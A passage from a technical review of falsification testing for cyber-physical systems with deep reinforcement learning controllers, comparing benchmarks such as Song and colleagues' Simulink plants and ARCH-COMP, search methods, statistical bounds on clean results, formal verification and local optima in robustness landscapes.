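| Steam condenser | PID | DDPG, PPO, A2C | Error ≤ 0.5, 30–35 s | 56 |
| Water tank | PID | DDPG, TD3 | Error ≤ 0.2, 5–6, 11–12 and 17–18 s | 919 |

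The number of blocks is a common but rough measure of a Simulink model's complexity. By this measure, the water tank model is five times as complex as the rocket landing model.

Song and colleagues wrote up to five classes of specification for each plant. The table shows them for three plants. In it, μ is the relative error in the engine's air-to-fuel ratio, G means "always" and F means "eventually".

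| Class | Pattern | Cruise control | Fuel control | Steam condenser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard safety | G φ | Gap ≥ safe distance | μ ≤ 0.2 | Error ≤ 0.5 |
| Soft safety | G φ | Speed ≤ set speed | μ = 0 | Error = 0 |
| Steady state | F G φ | Gap ≥ safe distance + 0.2 for 40 s | μ ≤ 0.1 for 20 s | Error ≤ 0.4 for 4 s |
| Resilience | G (φ → F ψ) | If the steady-state condition fails, it holds again within 1 s | If μ exceeds 0.1, it returns within 1 s | None |
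| Liveness | F φ | Speed reaches 1 m/s | None | None |

Song and colleagues used soft safety to measure the average and largest errors. They did not require it to hold, because no real controller keeps an error at exactly zero. For steady state, they measured the share of time that the system spent within the limit, and for resilience, the share of disturbances from which it recovered in time. Liveness detects controllers that stay safe by doing nothing. Song and colleagues used all of these measures to compare the controllers on 100 random inputs, but they ran the falsifiers only on hard safety.

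In cruise control, the conventional controller uses a linear model to predict the motion of both cars. The reward for the DRL controllers favors speeds close to the target and penalizes unsafe gaps between the cars.

The steam condenser is a sealed vessel in a power station in which cooling water turns steam back into liquid. The external input is the flow of steam, and the controller adjusts the flow of cooling water to hold the pressure at a reference value. The DRL controller is rewarded for reaching that pressure quickly and staying there. Once the pressure has nearly settled, the reward function amplifies the remaining error so that training continues to reduce it. The safety requirement covers only the last five seconds of a 35-second run, so large pressure swings at the start do not count as violations.

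Toyota's fuel-control model has two external inputs, the pedal angle and the engine speed. The controller decides how much fuel to inject and tries to keep the air-to-fuel ratio AF near a reference value:

$$\mu = \frac{|AF - AF_{ref}|}{AF_{ref}}$$

The conventional controller has two parts. One corrects the fuel command based on the measured ratio, and the other estimates the air flowing into the cylinder and predicts how much fuel the cylinder will need. In the DRL version, a network issues the fuel command. Its reward is higher for a smaller μ and is reduced if μ passes a threshold. A small penalty based on the network's previous action encourages steady control.

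On the 100 random inputs, the DRL controllers did better than the conventional controllers on hard safety in two of the nine systems, the steam condenser and the water tank, where the PID controllers briefly overshot the limit. The DRL controllers did worse on valet parking and the wind turbine. Song and colleagues suggest that a single DRL controller copes poorly with several outputs or many requirements.

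Song and colleagues tried to falsify only systems that had passed all 100 random runs, whereas Shi and colleagues kept only tasks with known failures. Falsification rates should therefore be lower on Song's Simulink set than on Shi's Python set, even if the controllers are equally safe.

The published results do not quite follow the stated rule. Four controllers failed on the first simulation in all 30 searches with each of the four search methods: the conventional condenser controller, both DRL controllers for valet parking and the DRL controller for the rocket. These controllers therefore cannot show which search method is better.

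Other researchers have reused these plants with different controllers and limits. *Benchmarks*, an undated project page, describes a set with cruise control, fuel control, the steam condenser and the water tank, each with two neural-network controllers. The cruise-control networks take the gap, the relative speed and the ego car's speed as inputs, and one requirement combines the safe distance with a speed limit of 30. The page describes both supervised learning and DRL as ways to obtain such networks but does not specify which was used for each controller, so results on this set may not concern DRL controllers at all. The page uses "WT" for the water tank, whereas Song and colleagues' paper uses it for a wind turbine.

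Yusuf and Gaaloul (2025), in *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, searched open repositories, research papers and competition workshops for suitable models. They ended up with all of Song and colleagues' nine systems except the water tank, which suggests that few public alternatives exist. They used a conventional and a DRL version of each. The DRL versions had on average 25.7% more core blocks and 20.5% more connections between blocks.

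### The ARCH-COMP competition

ARCH-COMP is a competition run as part of a workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems. Hybrid systems combine continuous motion with sudden switches, such as gear changes. In the falsification category, participants agree on the tasks, run their tools on their own machines and submit the inputs they found. An organiser then checks that each input breaks the requirement. Ernst and colleagues had called for this kind of validation in their report on the 2020 competition.

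The table lists the systems in the 2026 report by Khandait and colleagues and one requirement for each. The last column gives how many values a search must choose in the fixed input format.

| Plant | Controller | Example requirement | Search dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic transmission | Conventional | Speed below 120 for 20 s | 20 |
| Engine fuel control | Conventional | μ below 0.007 from 11 to 50 s | 11 |
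| Levitating magnet | Neural network | Position returns to its target after a change | 3 |
| Five cars in a line | Conventional | Gap between last two at most 40 for 100 s | 40 |
| F-16 aircraft | Conventional | Altitude above 0 for 15 s | 3 |
| Steam condenser | Recurrent neural network | Pressure between 87 and 87.5 from 30 to 35 s | 20 |
| Pacemaker | Conventional | Pace count reaches 8 but never exceeds 15 in 10 s | 5 |
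| Five synthetic systems | None | Output below 20 for 24 s | 4 or 8 |

The magnet and the steam condenser are the only systems with neural-network controllers, and they account for three of the 29 requirements for 2026. Earlier competitions also ran one of the magnet requirements with a looser tolerance. Most rankings of falsifiers in this category therefore come from tests on conventional controllers, and none of its entries is known to test a DRL controller. Song and colleagues describe the 2020 falsification benchmark as containing only traditional systems, which is slightly overstated because it already included both neural-network controllers.

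The magnet's main requirement resembles Song and colleagues' resilience class. The input is a target position between 1 and 3, and the tolerance is 0.005 plus 3% of the target, or 0.065 for a target of 2. If the magnet's distance from its target exceeds the tolerance, it must get back within it in at most two seconds and then stay within it for one second. In the condenser task, the steam flow may vary only between 3.99 and 4.01, about a quarter of a percent either side of 4.

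These two tasks differed greatly in difficulty in 2020. In the fixed format, Breach found a violation for the magnet after six simulations in all 50 searches. For the condenser, six of the seven tool configurations failed in every search. The seventh, ARIsTEO, succeeded every time with a single simulation of the original system. It searches on a model that takes less computation to simulate, then checks its findings on the original.

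ARCH-COMP also has a separate category for neural-network control systems, where participants try to prove that requirements hold. Song and colleagues judged the 2020 edition's systems to be fewer and simpler than their own, and gave cart-pole as an example.

### Gym and driving simulators

Gym, a Python toolkit from OpenAI, gives reinforcement learning researchers a common interface to many tasks, including its own version of cart-pole. This makes it easy to train a controller and swap it for another. The tasks come with rewards and stopping conditions but no STL specifications, so a tester has to write those. Driving simulators add roads and other vehicles, and the search can include how those vehicles behave, as it does for the lead car in Kuutti and colleagues' motorway tests.

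### Who sets the limits?

Experimenters choose the threshold in a safety requirement, and it varies widely even for the same plant. For fuel control with a reference ratio of 14.7, Song and colleagues allow a relative deviation of 0.2 (a range of about 11.8 to 17.6), the later *Benchmarks* set allows 0.15 (12.5 to 16.9), and ARCH-COMP allows 0.007 in normal driving (14.6 to 14.8). The difference is probably due in part to the time window, since the ARCH-COMP requirement applies only after the first 11 seconds and the others apply from the start. Even so, a "violation in fuel control" can mean a small drift in one paper and a badly wrong mixture in another.

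The water tank's limit also rose from 0.2 in Song and colleagues' paper to 0.86 in the later set, which checks it at different times. For the cart-pole, Zhu and colleagues required the pole to stay within 30 degrees, whereas Shi and colleagues allow 90 degrees but also limit velocity. A pole leaning at 60 degrees therefore breaks only the original requirement, while a cart moving too fast can break only the later one. In Gym's version, a run ends once the pole leans more than 12 degrees. For the pendulum, Zhu and colleagues introduced a limit of 90 degrees but then reported results for a limit of 23.

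Some benchmarks set limits mainly to make the search interesting. Ernst and colleagues write that the fuel-control limits in the competition make falsification possible but reasonably hard, and that the requirements for the five cars are artificial, built to study how a formula's complexity affects the search. This is sensible for comparing tools, but it means that the difficulty of finding a violation depends partly on how the benchmark was designed and does not measure how safe the controller is. For example, getting the automatic transmission to reach 120.2 when the limit is 120 is a hard search problem, but the violation does not show that the car is dangerous.

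### Can the tasks tell a good search from a bad one?

In *Falsification of Hybrid Systems Using Adaptive Probabilistic Search*, Ernst, Sedwards and colleagues (2021) tested a falsifier that builds an input signal piece by piece and tries coarse signals, made of a few long segments, more often than fine ones. Their original algorithm uses robustness to guide this process, but a fully random version performed just as well on standard benchmarks. They proposed the random version as a new baseline for the field and concluded that researchers need benchmarks that better distinguish between search methods.

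Uniform random sampling never found an input that broke the transmission's speed limit, so not every random search is enough. In the 2020 competition, a search from the same line of work, which favours coarse signals, found one in all 50 runs, after 33 simulations on average. Its preference for simple signals seems to explain much of its success, and many standard tasks have simple failing inputs.

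Breach's results from 2020 show a related problem. In the fixed format, it attempted 23 requirements, not counting the magnet's looser variant:

- It falsified 14 of them in every search, after at most seven simulations on average.
- It never falsified seven of them.
- Only two fell between these extremes.

Breach tries extreme inputs first, so the 14 easy tasks mostly test whether one of those inputs works and provide little evidence about its optimiser. The eight Python tasks are similarly split. PSY-TaLiRo succeeded in at least 96% of trials on four of them and in none on three others.

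Success on the first simulation does not always mean that a task is trivial, however. Ernst and colleagues found it remarkable that several tools needed only a few simulations on tasks where others failed. Some tools, including Akazaki and colleagues' reinforcement learning agent, choose the input while the simulation is running and can adjust it as they go. Counting simulations does not distinguish such a run from a lucky guess made in advance.

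Repeated use of the same public tasks also biases the results. The transmission, fuel control, magnet, five cars, F-16 and condenser were in the 2020 competition and remained in 2026. Despite the rule against using prior knowledge of the solutions, developers inevitably learn what works. For one FalStar configuration in 2020, the team set the number of control points between two and four because it already knew that this was enough to falsify all the transmission tasks, and it kept that setting for the other systems. ATheNA's developers say they reverse-engineered each model to write a search hint for every requirement. A good result from such a tool may not carry over to a system that nobody has studied.

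In 2020 Ernst and colleagues also asked for harder benchmarks, preferably sorted by difficulty. One response was the five synthetic systems, SB1 to SB5, that Khandait and colleagues introduced in the 2025 competition. A program called FalBenchGen generated them by training a model on input and output signals that satisfy a given STL formula. Each system has one or two inputs between 0 and 1, and one or two outputs. SB1's output, for example, must stay below 20 for 24 seconds.

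Automatic generation removes the need to find an open industrial model, and it could supply tasks that developers have not yet tuned their tools for. Not all of the formulas are new, though, since SB4 and SB5 closely follow two of the five-car requirements and use the same thresholds. The synthetic systems also have no separate plant and controller, so they can be used to test a search method, but not to test whether it works on a DRL controller in a feedback loop.

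### Python or Simulink

The programming platform often determines which tools researchers compare. Shi and colleagues excluded seven falsification and verification tools, including Breach, ForeSee and ARIsTEO, because the tools were built for MATLAB or Simulink and the Zhu tasks run in Python. They reasoned that different languages would distort the timings and that connecting the tools would be difficult. That left PSY-TaLiRo, which they describe as the only Python-native falsification toolbox, and they ran it with simulated annealing. Their comparison therefore doesn't show how CMA-ES or Nelder-Mead would perform on the same tasks. Song and colleagues, working in Simulink, tested both methods along with SOAR and simulated annealing, the only kind of search that appears in both studies.

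Some falsifiers can be tested across platforms. PSY-TaLiRo, for example, also takes part in ARCH-COMP, where the models typically run in MATLAB or Simulink. Models can also be translated, but this takes work and can change the system's behaviour. For the falsifier zlscheck, all the 2020 competition models were rewritten by hand in another language, Zélus. Every counterexample was then replayed on the original Simulink models and discarded if it no longer broke the requirement.

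## How often do standard falsifiers find failures, and what does finding none mean?

The main evidence is an experiment in which Song and colleagues ran four standard search methods on their nine Simulink plants. At least one method found a failure in 8 of the 9 conventional controllers and in 11 of the 23 DRL controllers. No method found a failure in the other 12 DRL controllers. They may be safer, or their failures may be harder to find, and the falsification results alone cannot show which.

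### Four methods and 32 controllers

Nelder-Mead and CMA-ES ran in Breach, while simulated annealing and SOAR ran in S-TaLiRo. All four methods depend partly on chance, so Song and colleagues repeated every search 30 times, with up to 300 simulations each time. They tested only the hard safety requirement of each plant. The table shows how many of the 30 searches found a counterexample. An asterisk marks controllers that failed on the first simulation of every search.

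| Plant | Controller | Nelder-Mead | CMA-ES | Simulated annealing | SOAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Conventional | 3 | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| Cruise control | DDPG | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cruise control | TD3 | 25 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Cruise control | SAC | 1 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Lane keeping | Conventional | 30 | 27 | 24 | 30 |
| Lane keeping | DDPG | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lane keeping | PPO | 30 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
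| Lane keeping | A2C | 30 | 30 | 29 | 30 |
| Lane keeping | SAC | 30 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Valet parking | Conventional | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Valet parking | DDPG and TD3, each* | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Chemical reactor | Conventional | 28 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Chemical reactor | DDPG, PPO and TD3, each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rocket landing | Conventional | 20 | 16 | 13 | 9 |
| Rocket landing | DDPG* | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
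| Fuel control | Conventional | 0 | 0 | 9 | 11 |
| Fuel control | DDPG | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fuel control | PPO | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Fuel control | A2C | 30 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Wind turbine | Conventional | 30 | 0 | 20 | 30 |
| Wind turbine | DDPG and PPO, each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steam condenser | Conventional* | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Steam condenser | DDPG, PPO and A2C, each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Water tank | Conventional | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
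| Water tank | DDPG and TD3, each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four controllers marked with an asterisk cannot be used to judge how good a search is. Excluding them, the falsifiers found failures in 7 of 8 conventional controllers and 8 of 20 DRL controllers. Individual searches also succeeded more often on the conventional controllers, about 55% of the time compared with 20% on the DRL controllers.

The simulation budget affected some of these results. The two searches that found failures in the cruise-control DDPG controller each needed more than 140 simulations, and simulated annealing succeeded only once against the SAC version, after 272 of the 300 simulations allowed. With a budget of 100, no search would have found a failure in the DDPG controller. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues capped their language-model falsifier at 100 simulations to save money, and they warn that the cap may make its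 falsification rate look too low.

### Where the methods disagreed

The methods differed most on the fuel-control PPO controller. Nelder-Mead found a failure in all 30 searches, taking on average 6.8 simulations and less than ten seconds. CMA-ES found one in 10 of 30 searches. Simulated annealing and SOAR found none in a combined 18,000 simulations. A tester who had only S-TaLiRo might have concluded that this controller was safe.

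The pattern was reversed on the conventional fuel controller, where both S-TaLiRo methods found failures and both Breach methods found none. This suggests that something other than the optimisation algorithm affected the results, such as which inputs each tool tries first or how it builds a signal. If Song and colleagues ran Breach as in the 2020 competition, where Nelder-Mead started only after 100 simulations, Nelder-Mead probably played no part in finding the PPO controller's failures. The result of 30 against 0 therefore compares two tools with their settings and shouldn't be credited to the algorithm alone.

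Song and colleagues observe that every method failed to falsify at least one controller that another method falsified. They write that this "proves" the no-free-lunch theorem, and *RQ2*, the project's web page on the experiment, repeats the claim. David Wolpert and William Macready's 1997 theorem states that any two search algorithms that never repeat an input perform equally well when averaged over all possible objective functions on a finite set of inputs.

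For example, suppose a system has two possible inputs, A and B, and each either fails or passes, so there are four possible systems. With a budget of one simulation, a search that tries A finds a failure in two of the four systems, and so does a search that tries B. Neither search can be better on average unless some systems are more common than others.

Such a theorem already has a mathematical proof, which no experiment could provide. The 32 controllers are also a very small, structured selection from all possible functions, so one method can beat all the others on them without contradicting the theorem. Nelder-Mead nearly did so, falsifying all 11 of the DRL controllers that any method falsified. The only controller that another method falsified and Nelder-Mead didn't was the conventional one for fuel control.

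The results do illustrate the lesson people usually draw from the theorem, which is to try several methods. If Song and colleagues had used only SOAR, 17 DRL controllers would have passed instead of 12.

### Twelve controllers that no method broke

The 12 are all the DRL controllers for the chemical reactor, steam condenser, wind turbine and water tank, plus the DDPG controllers for fuel control and lane keeping. The project team has interpreted these results in two ways. In the paper, Song and colleagues conclude that falsification fails to handle several AI-controlled systems and that the field needs new testing methods. *RQ2* instead treats the absence of failures found on the reactor as proof, "to a certain extent", that the DRL controllers perform well.

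The evidence that the DRL controllers are safer is strongest on the reactor, condenser and water tank. On these three plants, the same methods found violations in 358 of 360 searches on the conventional controllers, so they can find violations of these requirements. They found none in 960 searches on the eight DRL controllers. On the condenser and water tank, the difference also has a physical explanation, since the DRL controllers gave steady commands and so avoided the PID controllers' brief overshoots.

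However, changing the controller also changes how robustness varies from one input to the next, which can make a search stall before it reaches a failure. The table cannot rule this out because it records only successful searches and the effort they took, so a controller that stayed far from the limit looks the same as one that nearly reached it. Publishing the lowest robustness reached in each failed search would help to distinguish these cases.

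The wind turbine results are harder to explain. The turbine's DRL controllers did worse than the conventional one in the 100 random simulations, so at least one of those simulations broke the hard safety requirement. Yet 240 guided searches on these controllers, averaging 300 simulations each (72,000 in total), found no failures. If 1% of random inputs caused a failure, 300 random inputs would include at least one failure about 95% of the time. The searches may have used a different range or format of inputs, or one of the two results may be wrong. In either case, the searches' failure to find a violation is weak evidence that the wind turbine controllers are safe.

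The cruise-control DDPG controller shows how easily a real failure can escape notice. Only 2 of its 120 searches succeeded. If every search had that same chance of success, the probability that 30 searches all find nothing would be

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{2}{120}\right)^{30} \approx 0.60$$

If each search succeeded at the observed rate of 2 in 120, repeating all 120 searches on this controller would find nothing about 13% of the time. Song and colleagues would then have listed it among the controllers with no known failure. Two successes are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and it could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.2% and 6%. At 0.2%, all 120 searches would find nothing nearly 80% of the time.

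Such rare successes are easy to overlook even after a search has found them. Song and colleagues also built 16 hybrid controllers for four of the plants, each combining a conventional controller with a DRL one. Some averaged the two commands, some switched between the two controllers at random every 0.1 or 1 second, and some switched according to the situation. The four search methods broke 8 of the 16. The paper's discussion lists the averaging controller for the reactor among those that no method broke, but the results table shows that SOAR broke it once, after 189 simulations.

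A hybrid of two controllers can also be less safe than the better controller alone. On the reactor, switching at random once a second led to failures in 90 of 120 searches, although no search had found a failure in any of the reactor's DRL controllers. Switching every 0.1 seconds led to none.

### A partial rerun in 2025

Yusuf and Gaaloul repeated part of the experiment, using simulated annealing in S-TaLiRo with the same 30 searches and 300 simulations. They tested eight requirements from ARCH-COMP on the fuel-control, wind-turbine and condenser plants, each with a conventional and a DDPG controller.

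The search falsified seven of the eight requirements on the conventional controllers and five on the DRL controllers, according to the paper's text, but one of its tables gives eight and six. On average, 26.25 of 30 searches per requirement succeeded on the conventional controllers and 18.25 on the DRL controllers. The 26.25 average matches the count of seven exactly if every search succeeded on those seven requirements and none succeeded on the eighth.

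Song and colleagues found no failure in any of the condenser's DRL controllers, while Yusuf and Gaaloul later found failures in 29 of 30 searches with A2C, 26 with DDPG, 25 with TD3 and 24 with PPO. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Yusuf and Gaaloul used a stricter requirement. The original requirement allowed the pressure to be up to 0.5 above or below its reference value, while the new one required it to stay between 87 and 87.5, a band half as wide. A controller can therefore meet the original requirement and still violate the new one. The networks may differ too, since the 2022 benchmark had no TD3 controller for the condenser.

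Yusuf and Gaaloul also report that finding a violation took 73.9 seconds on average with the DRL controllers and 0.2 seconds with the conventional one. They take this as a sign that AI makes systems harder to test. But the figures come from the condenser alone, where the conventional controller had already failed on the first simulation in 2022. The gap could be much smaller on a plant with a better conventional controller. Nobody appears to have rerun all 32 controllers, so most of the 2022 results still rest on a single experiment.

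### The statistics of a clean result

Random testing gives a clean result a precise meaning. Suppose a tester draws n inputs independently from a fixed distribution, simulates them all and sees no failure. If p is the probability that one such input causes a failure, the chance of this outcome is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the tester can rule out any p that makes this chance smaller than 5%. The largest remaining value is

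$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Even if none of the 100 random simulations that Song and colleagues ran on each controller had failed, they could therefore show only that the failure probability is below about 3%. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million simulations without a failure. In the Nelder-Mead searches on the conventional rocket controller, a simulation took about 52 seconds, so three million would take one machine about five years.

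The bound does not apply to a guided search, which chooses each input based on earlier results, so its inputs are not independent and do not follow a fixed distribution. A search may sample a few inputs across the whole range, settle near a promising one and run its remaining 280 simulations there, which provides almost no evidence about the rest of the range. Each of the 12 controllers passed 36,000 simulations. If those had been independent random draws, the bound would have put the failure probability below 0.01%, but the searches that Song and colleagues ran do not support that figure.

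A guided search that finds nothing may still be better evidence of safety than the same number of random simulations, because it concentrates on inputs where failures seem most likely, but it is hard to say how much better. Part-X addresses this by estimating the share of inputs that lead to failure as it searches. The 2025 competition report by Khandait and colleagues has a separate section on tools with probabilistic guarantees.

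The 3/n rule does work if each whole search counts as one trial, since repeated searches are independent of each other. It then limits how often the search succeeds:

| Searches, all without a failure | Highest success rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10, as in ARCH-COMP | 26% |
| 30, as for each method in the 2022 experiment | 9.5% |
| 120, as for all four methods together | 2.5% |

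The table uses the exact formula because 3/n is slightly too high for small numbers of searches. A low success rate for the search does not imply that the controller rarely fails. SOAR's success rate on the fuel-control PPO controller may well be zero, yet Breach finds failures in that controller in seconds.

To judge what clean searches show about a controller, a tester also needs to know how often the search would find a failure if one existed. Suppose the tester starts by giving the controller a 50% chance of having a failure, and any failure would be as hard to find as the one in the cruise-control DDPG controller, with a success rate of 2 in 120. After 30 clean searches, the probability of a failure drops to 38%, and after 120 it drops to 12%. If the search cannot find that type of failure at all, the probability stays at 50% no matter how many searches are run. One way to estimate the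 success rate would be to plant known faults in a controller and count how many the search finds.

Both kinds of bound also depend on the inputs the tester allowed. A million runs without a failure under gentle braking don't show how a controller handles hard braking. Kuutti and colleagues would have found no crashes with their reinforcement-trained controller if they had kept the lead car within the speeds used in training.

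### What formal verification adds

Random testing and formal verification can give very different results for the same DRL controllers, as Corsi, Amir and colleagues found in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They used the PPO algorithm to train more than 250 agents on Particle World, a simple task in which an agent must move through a two-dimensional arena to a target without hitting anything. They then examined the five best agents, which reached the target 91% to 97% of the time and had no collisions in 100 random trials.

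Corsi and colleagues next used Marabou, a neural network verifier, to check that the agent never chooses a step longer than the distance to the nearest obstacle in that direction. Marabou found inputs that broke this rule in all five networks. They write that none of the hundreds of trained models they analysed was safe on every input.

These queries concern only the network, so an unsafe input may combine sensor readings and positions that never occur together in the arena. Such an input is not automatically a counterexample for the closed loop. But the five agents also collided in practice, at rates of 0.21% to 0.62% in another of the paper's measurements. If these are shares of trials, they are consistent with the random tests finding no collisions. An agent that collides in 0.62% of trials has a 54% chance of completing 100 trials without a collision, and at 0.21% the chance is 81%.

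Corsi and colleagues used the verification results to reduce the computation needed to run a shield, a separate program that checks each action and replaces it if it is unsafe. With a shield checking every step, the agents had no collisions, but each run took 31 to 40 times as much computation. The shield changed only 5% to 11% of the actions, so most of that computation was unnecessary.

To reduce the computation, they first used a sampling method to divide the network's input space into regions that looked safe or unsafe. They then used Marabou to try to prove that the apparently safe regions were safe, and counted any region that failed the check as unsafe. The shield could stay off in regions proved safe. It was then active 29% to 45% of the time, and the computation fell to 13–22 times that of an unshielded run.

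The proofs took between 1.4 and 2.3 hours per agent on a computing cluster, even though these networks had only two hidden layers of 16 neurons. For a second task, in which a robot navigates by laser sensor, the networks had two layers of 32 neurons, and Corsi and colleagues skipped formal verification to save time, relying instead on the sampling method's probabilistic estimate. The cart-pole network that Shi and colleagues tested with falsification is much larger, with hidden layers of 300, 250 and 200 neurons.

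Proving a requirement for the closed loop is harder still, because the proof has to follow the plant and the network together over many steps. Manganaris and colleagues describe three main approaches for continuous systems:

- Set propagation starts from a whole set of states and computes an enclosure of everywhere the system could be after each step. If the enclosure never touches the unsafe states, the system is safe from every starting state in the set. The enclosure is larger than the true set, though, and the excess can build up from step to step. If it does touch an unsafe state, that may be a false alarm.
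- Hamilton-Jacobi reachability treats disturbances as an opponent and computes the states from which the controller can stay safe against the worst of them. The traditional version divides the state space into a grid, so its cost grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 100 grid points per variable, the four-variable cart-pole needs 100 million points, and the 15-variable platoon of eight cars needs 10³⁰.
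- A barrier function assigns a number to each state, negative where the system starts, such that the system can never cross from negative to positive. Finding one proves safety for all time. Researchers often train a neural network to act as the barrier function, but training on samples does not guarantee that it meets the conditions everywhere, so it needs a proof of its own.

According to Manganaris and colleagues, set propagation depends on highly accurate, deterministic models of the plant. It has mostly succeeded in small simulations, such as quadrotors and simplified cars. Many verification tools also accept only shallow or moderately deep feedforward networks. A falsifier only has to run the simulator, so it doesn't need such a model or a particular kind of network.

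The ARCH-COMP category for verifying neural-network controllers gives an idea of the current scale. In Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, four tools attempt 12 benchmarks. The cruise-control network has five layers of 20 neurons. The safe-distance rule is the familiar one, but the question is much narrower than the one that Song and colleagues gave to their falsifiers:

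| | Verification benchmark, 2026 | Falsification experiment, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of run | 5 s | 50 s |
| Lead car's behaviour | One fixed braking command | Acceleration chosen by the search |
| A successful result | A proof for every allowed starting state | One input that breaks the rule |

The starting speeds in the verification benchmark vary by only 0.2 metres per second for each car. A proof would cover every combination within those ranges, but it would not show what happens after five seconds, or if the lead car brakes, speeds up and brakes again.

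Checking a neural network is NP-complete even without a plant attached, so the computing time of every known method explodes in the worst case. Sasaki and colleagues report that very large networks remain out of reach despite a decade of progress.

Some verification tools already use simulation to avoid wasted effort. One of the four, CORA, first simulates random runs and attempts a full proof only if none of them breaks the requirement. If one does, CORA analyses that run with its set-based method to confirm that the violation is not a numerical error. Another, CROWN-Reach, has a built-in sampling-based falsifier.

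## Why does the search get stuck in a local optimum?

A falsifier can miss a failure when it gets stuck at an input that no small change improves. Zhang, Ernst and colleagues (2018), in *Two-Layered Falsification of Hybrid Systems Guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search*, warn that a search that greedily reduces robustness can easily end in such a local minimum and miss a failing input elsewhere. Researchers often blame local optima for failed searches, but they rarely check whether that is the cause, and other problems produce the same result.

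### Three ways to find nothing

Write ρ(x) for the robustness of the run that input x produces. An input x* is a local minimum that blocks falsification if

$$0 < \rho(x^*) < \rho(x)\ \text{ for every other } x \text{ near } x^*, \quad\text{while } \rho(x') < 0 \text{ for some } x' \text{ farther away}$$

A search that accepts only improvements, and only makes small changes, stops at x* and never reaches x'.

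In a flat region, nearby inputs all have the same robustness. For example, a cruise-control run might start with a gap 22 metres longer than the safe distance. If the lead car pulls away fast enough, the margin never drops below 22 metres, so the robustness is 22 whether the lead car accelerates briskly or very hard. Comparing these runs therefore doesn't steer the search towards inputs that make the lead car brake.

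Sahin, Zhang and Arcuri (2025) call flatness "neutrality" and an abundance of local optima "ruggedness" in their study of web-service testing, *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation*.

A search can also run out of budget while its robustness is still falling. The three cases differ in ways that a tester can check:

| | Local minimum | Flat region | Budget ran out |
|---|---|---|---|
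| Lowest robustness over the last simulations | Constant | Constant | Still falling |
| Small changes to the best input | Raise the robustness | Leave it unchanged | Sometimes lower it |
| More simulations of the same kind | Rarely help | Help only by luck | Help |

A controller that never fails can show the same pattern as the first column, because once the search reaches the lowest possible robustness, which is still positive, no change lowers it further.

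Published success counts do not show whether a search got stuck in a local optimum. *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios* (Chang, Vargas and colleagues, 2026) argues that sampling methods such as cross-entropy may converge to local minima when the search has many dimensions, and proposes a reinforcement learning agent instead. With cars in a single lane, cross-entropy found about 528 counterexamples in 1,000 samples and the agent found 104. On a multi-lane road, the agent found 155 and cross-entropy 118. Variety matters too, because a search stuck in one local minimum could still collect many similar counterexamples. The agent's counterexamples were only slightly more varied in the single lane, and the comparison was mixed on the multi-lane road, so these results do not show whether either search got stuck.

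### One instant decides the score

The robustness of an "always" requirement is the smallest margin in the run, and this minimum can create a local optimum by itself. Suppose a single number x between 0 and 10 describes the input, and the smallest margin always occurs either 5 or 12 seconds into the run:

$$m_5(x) = (x-2)^2 + 1, \qquad m_{12}(x) = (x-8)^2 - 1, \qquad \rho(x) = \min(m_5(x),\, m_{12}(x))$$

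Each margin has only one local minimum, but the robustness, which is the minimum of the margins, has two, one of +1 at x = 2 and one of −1 at x = 8. Between them, the robustness peaks at about 9 near x = 4.8. A downhill search that starts to the left of this peak ends at x = 2 and finds no failure. If it minimised only the margin at 12 seconds, it would find the violation from any starting point.

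The robustness of "or" and "eventually" is computed with a maximum, which can stop a search even at a point that is not a local minimum. Suppose the robustness is the larger of 2a − b and 2b − a. At a = b = 5 it is 5. Changing a to 4 raises it to 6, changing a to 6 raises it to 7, and the same holds for b. A search that changes one number at a time therefore gets stuck there. Lowering both numbers to 4 reduces the robustness to 4, and continuing to lower them together produces a violation once both are negative. CMA-ES can avoid getting stuck because it learns which numbers should change together.

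Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues mention definitions of robustness that replace the hard minimum and maximum with smooth averages. This removes the sharp corners, which helps methods that need a gradient, but the valleys can remain. In the two-valley example, the smooth minimum that Akazaki and colleagues used for their reward is still almost exactly +1 at x = 2 and −1 at x = 8.

So the operators can create local minima, but it is less clear how often they do so in real benchmarks. *Learning-enabled Parameter Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems from Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) plots an STL-based loss for a model of a gene network along two random directions around the best solution found. The plot shows a wide slope leading down to a small, irregular local minimum, and the paper attributes the irregularity to the minimum and maximum operators. That is plausible, but the loss also depends on the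 gene network's nonlinear dynamics, and the plot cannot separate the two effects. The plot also varies the system's parameters, whereas a falsifier varies its inputs.

### What the plant contributes

A useful baseline is a closed loop in which the plant and controller are both linear. The output at each instant is then a weighted sum of the input numbers plus a constant. The margin below a fixed limit has the same form, so the robustness of "always stay below the limit" is the minimum of many such sums. This minimum is a concave function of the input numbers. Over a box of allowed inputs, it takes its lowest value at a corner, so if any input breaks the limit, some input made only of extreme values breaks it too.

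The function can still have local minima, because several corners may each be lower than the points around them. But a tester can find the lowest one by trying every corner, which takes 1,024 simulations for ten input numbers. This may partly explain why Breach, which tries extreme inputs first, does so well on systems that behave roughly linearly.

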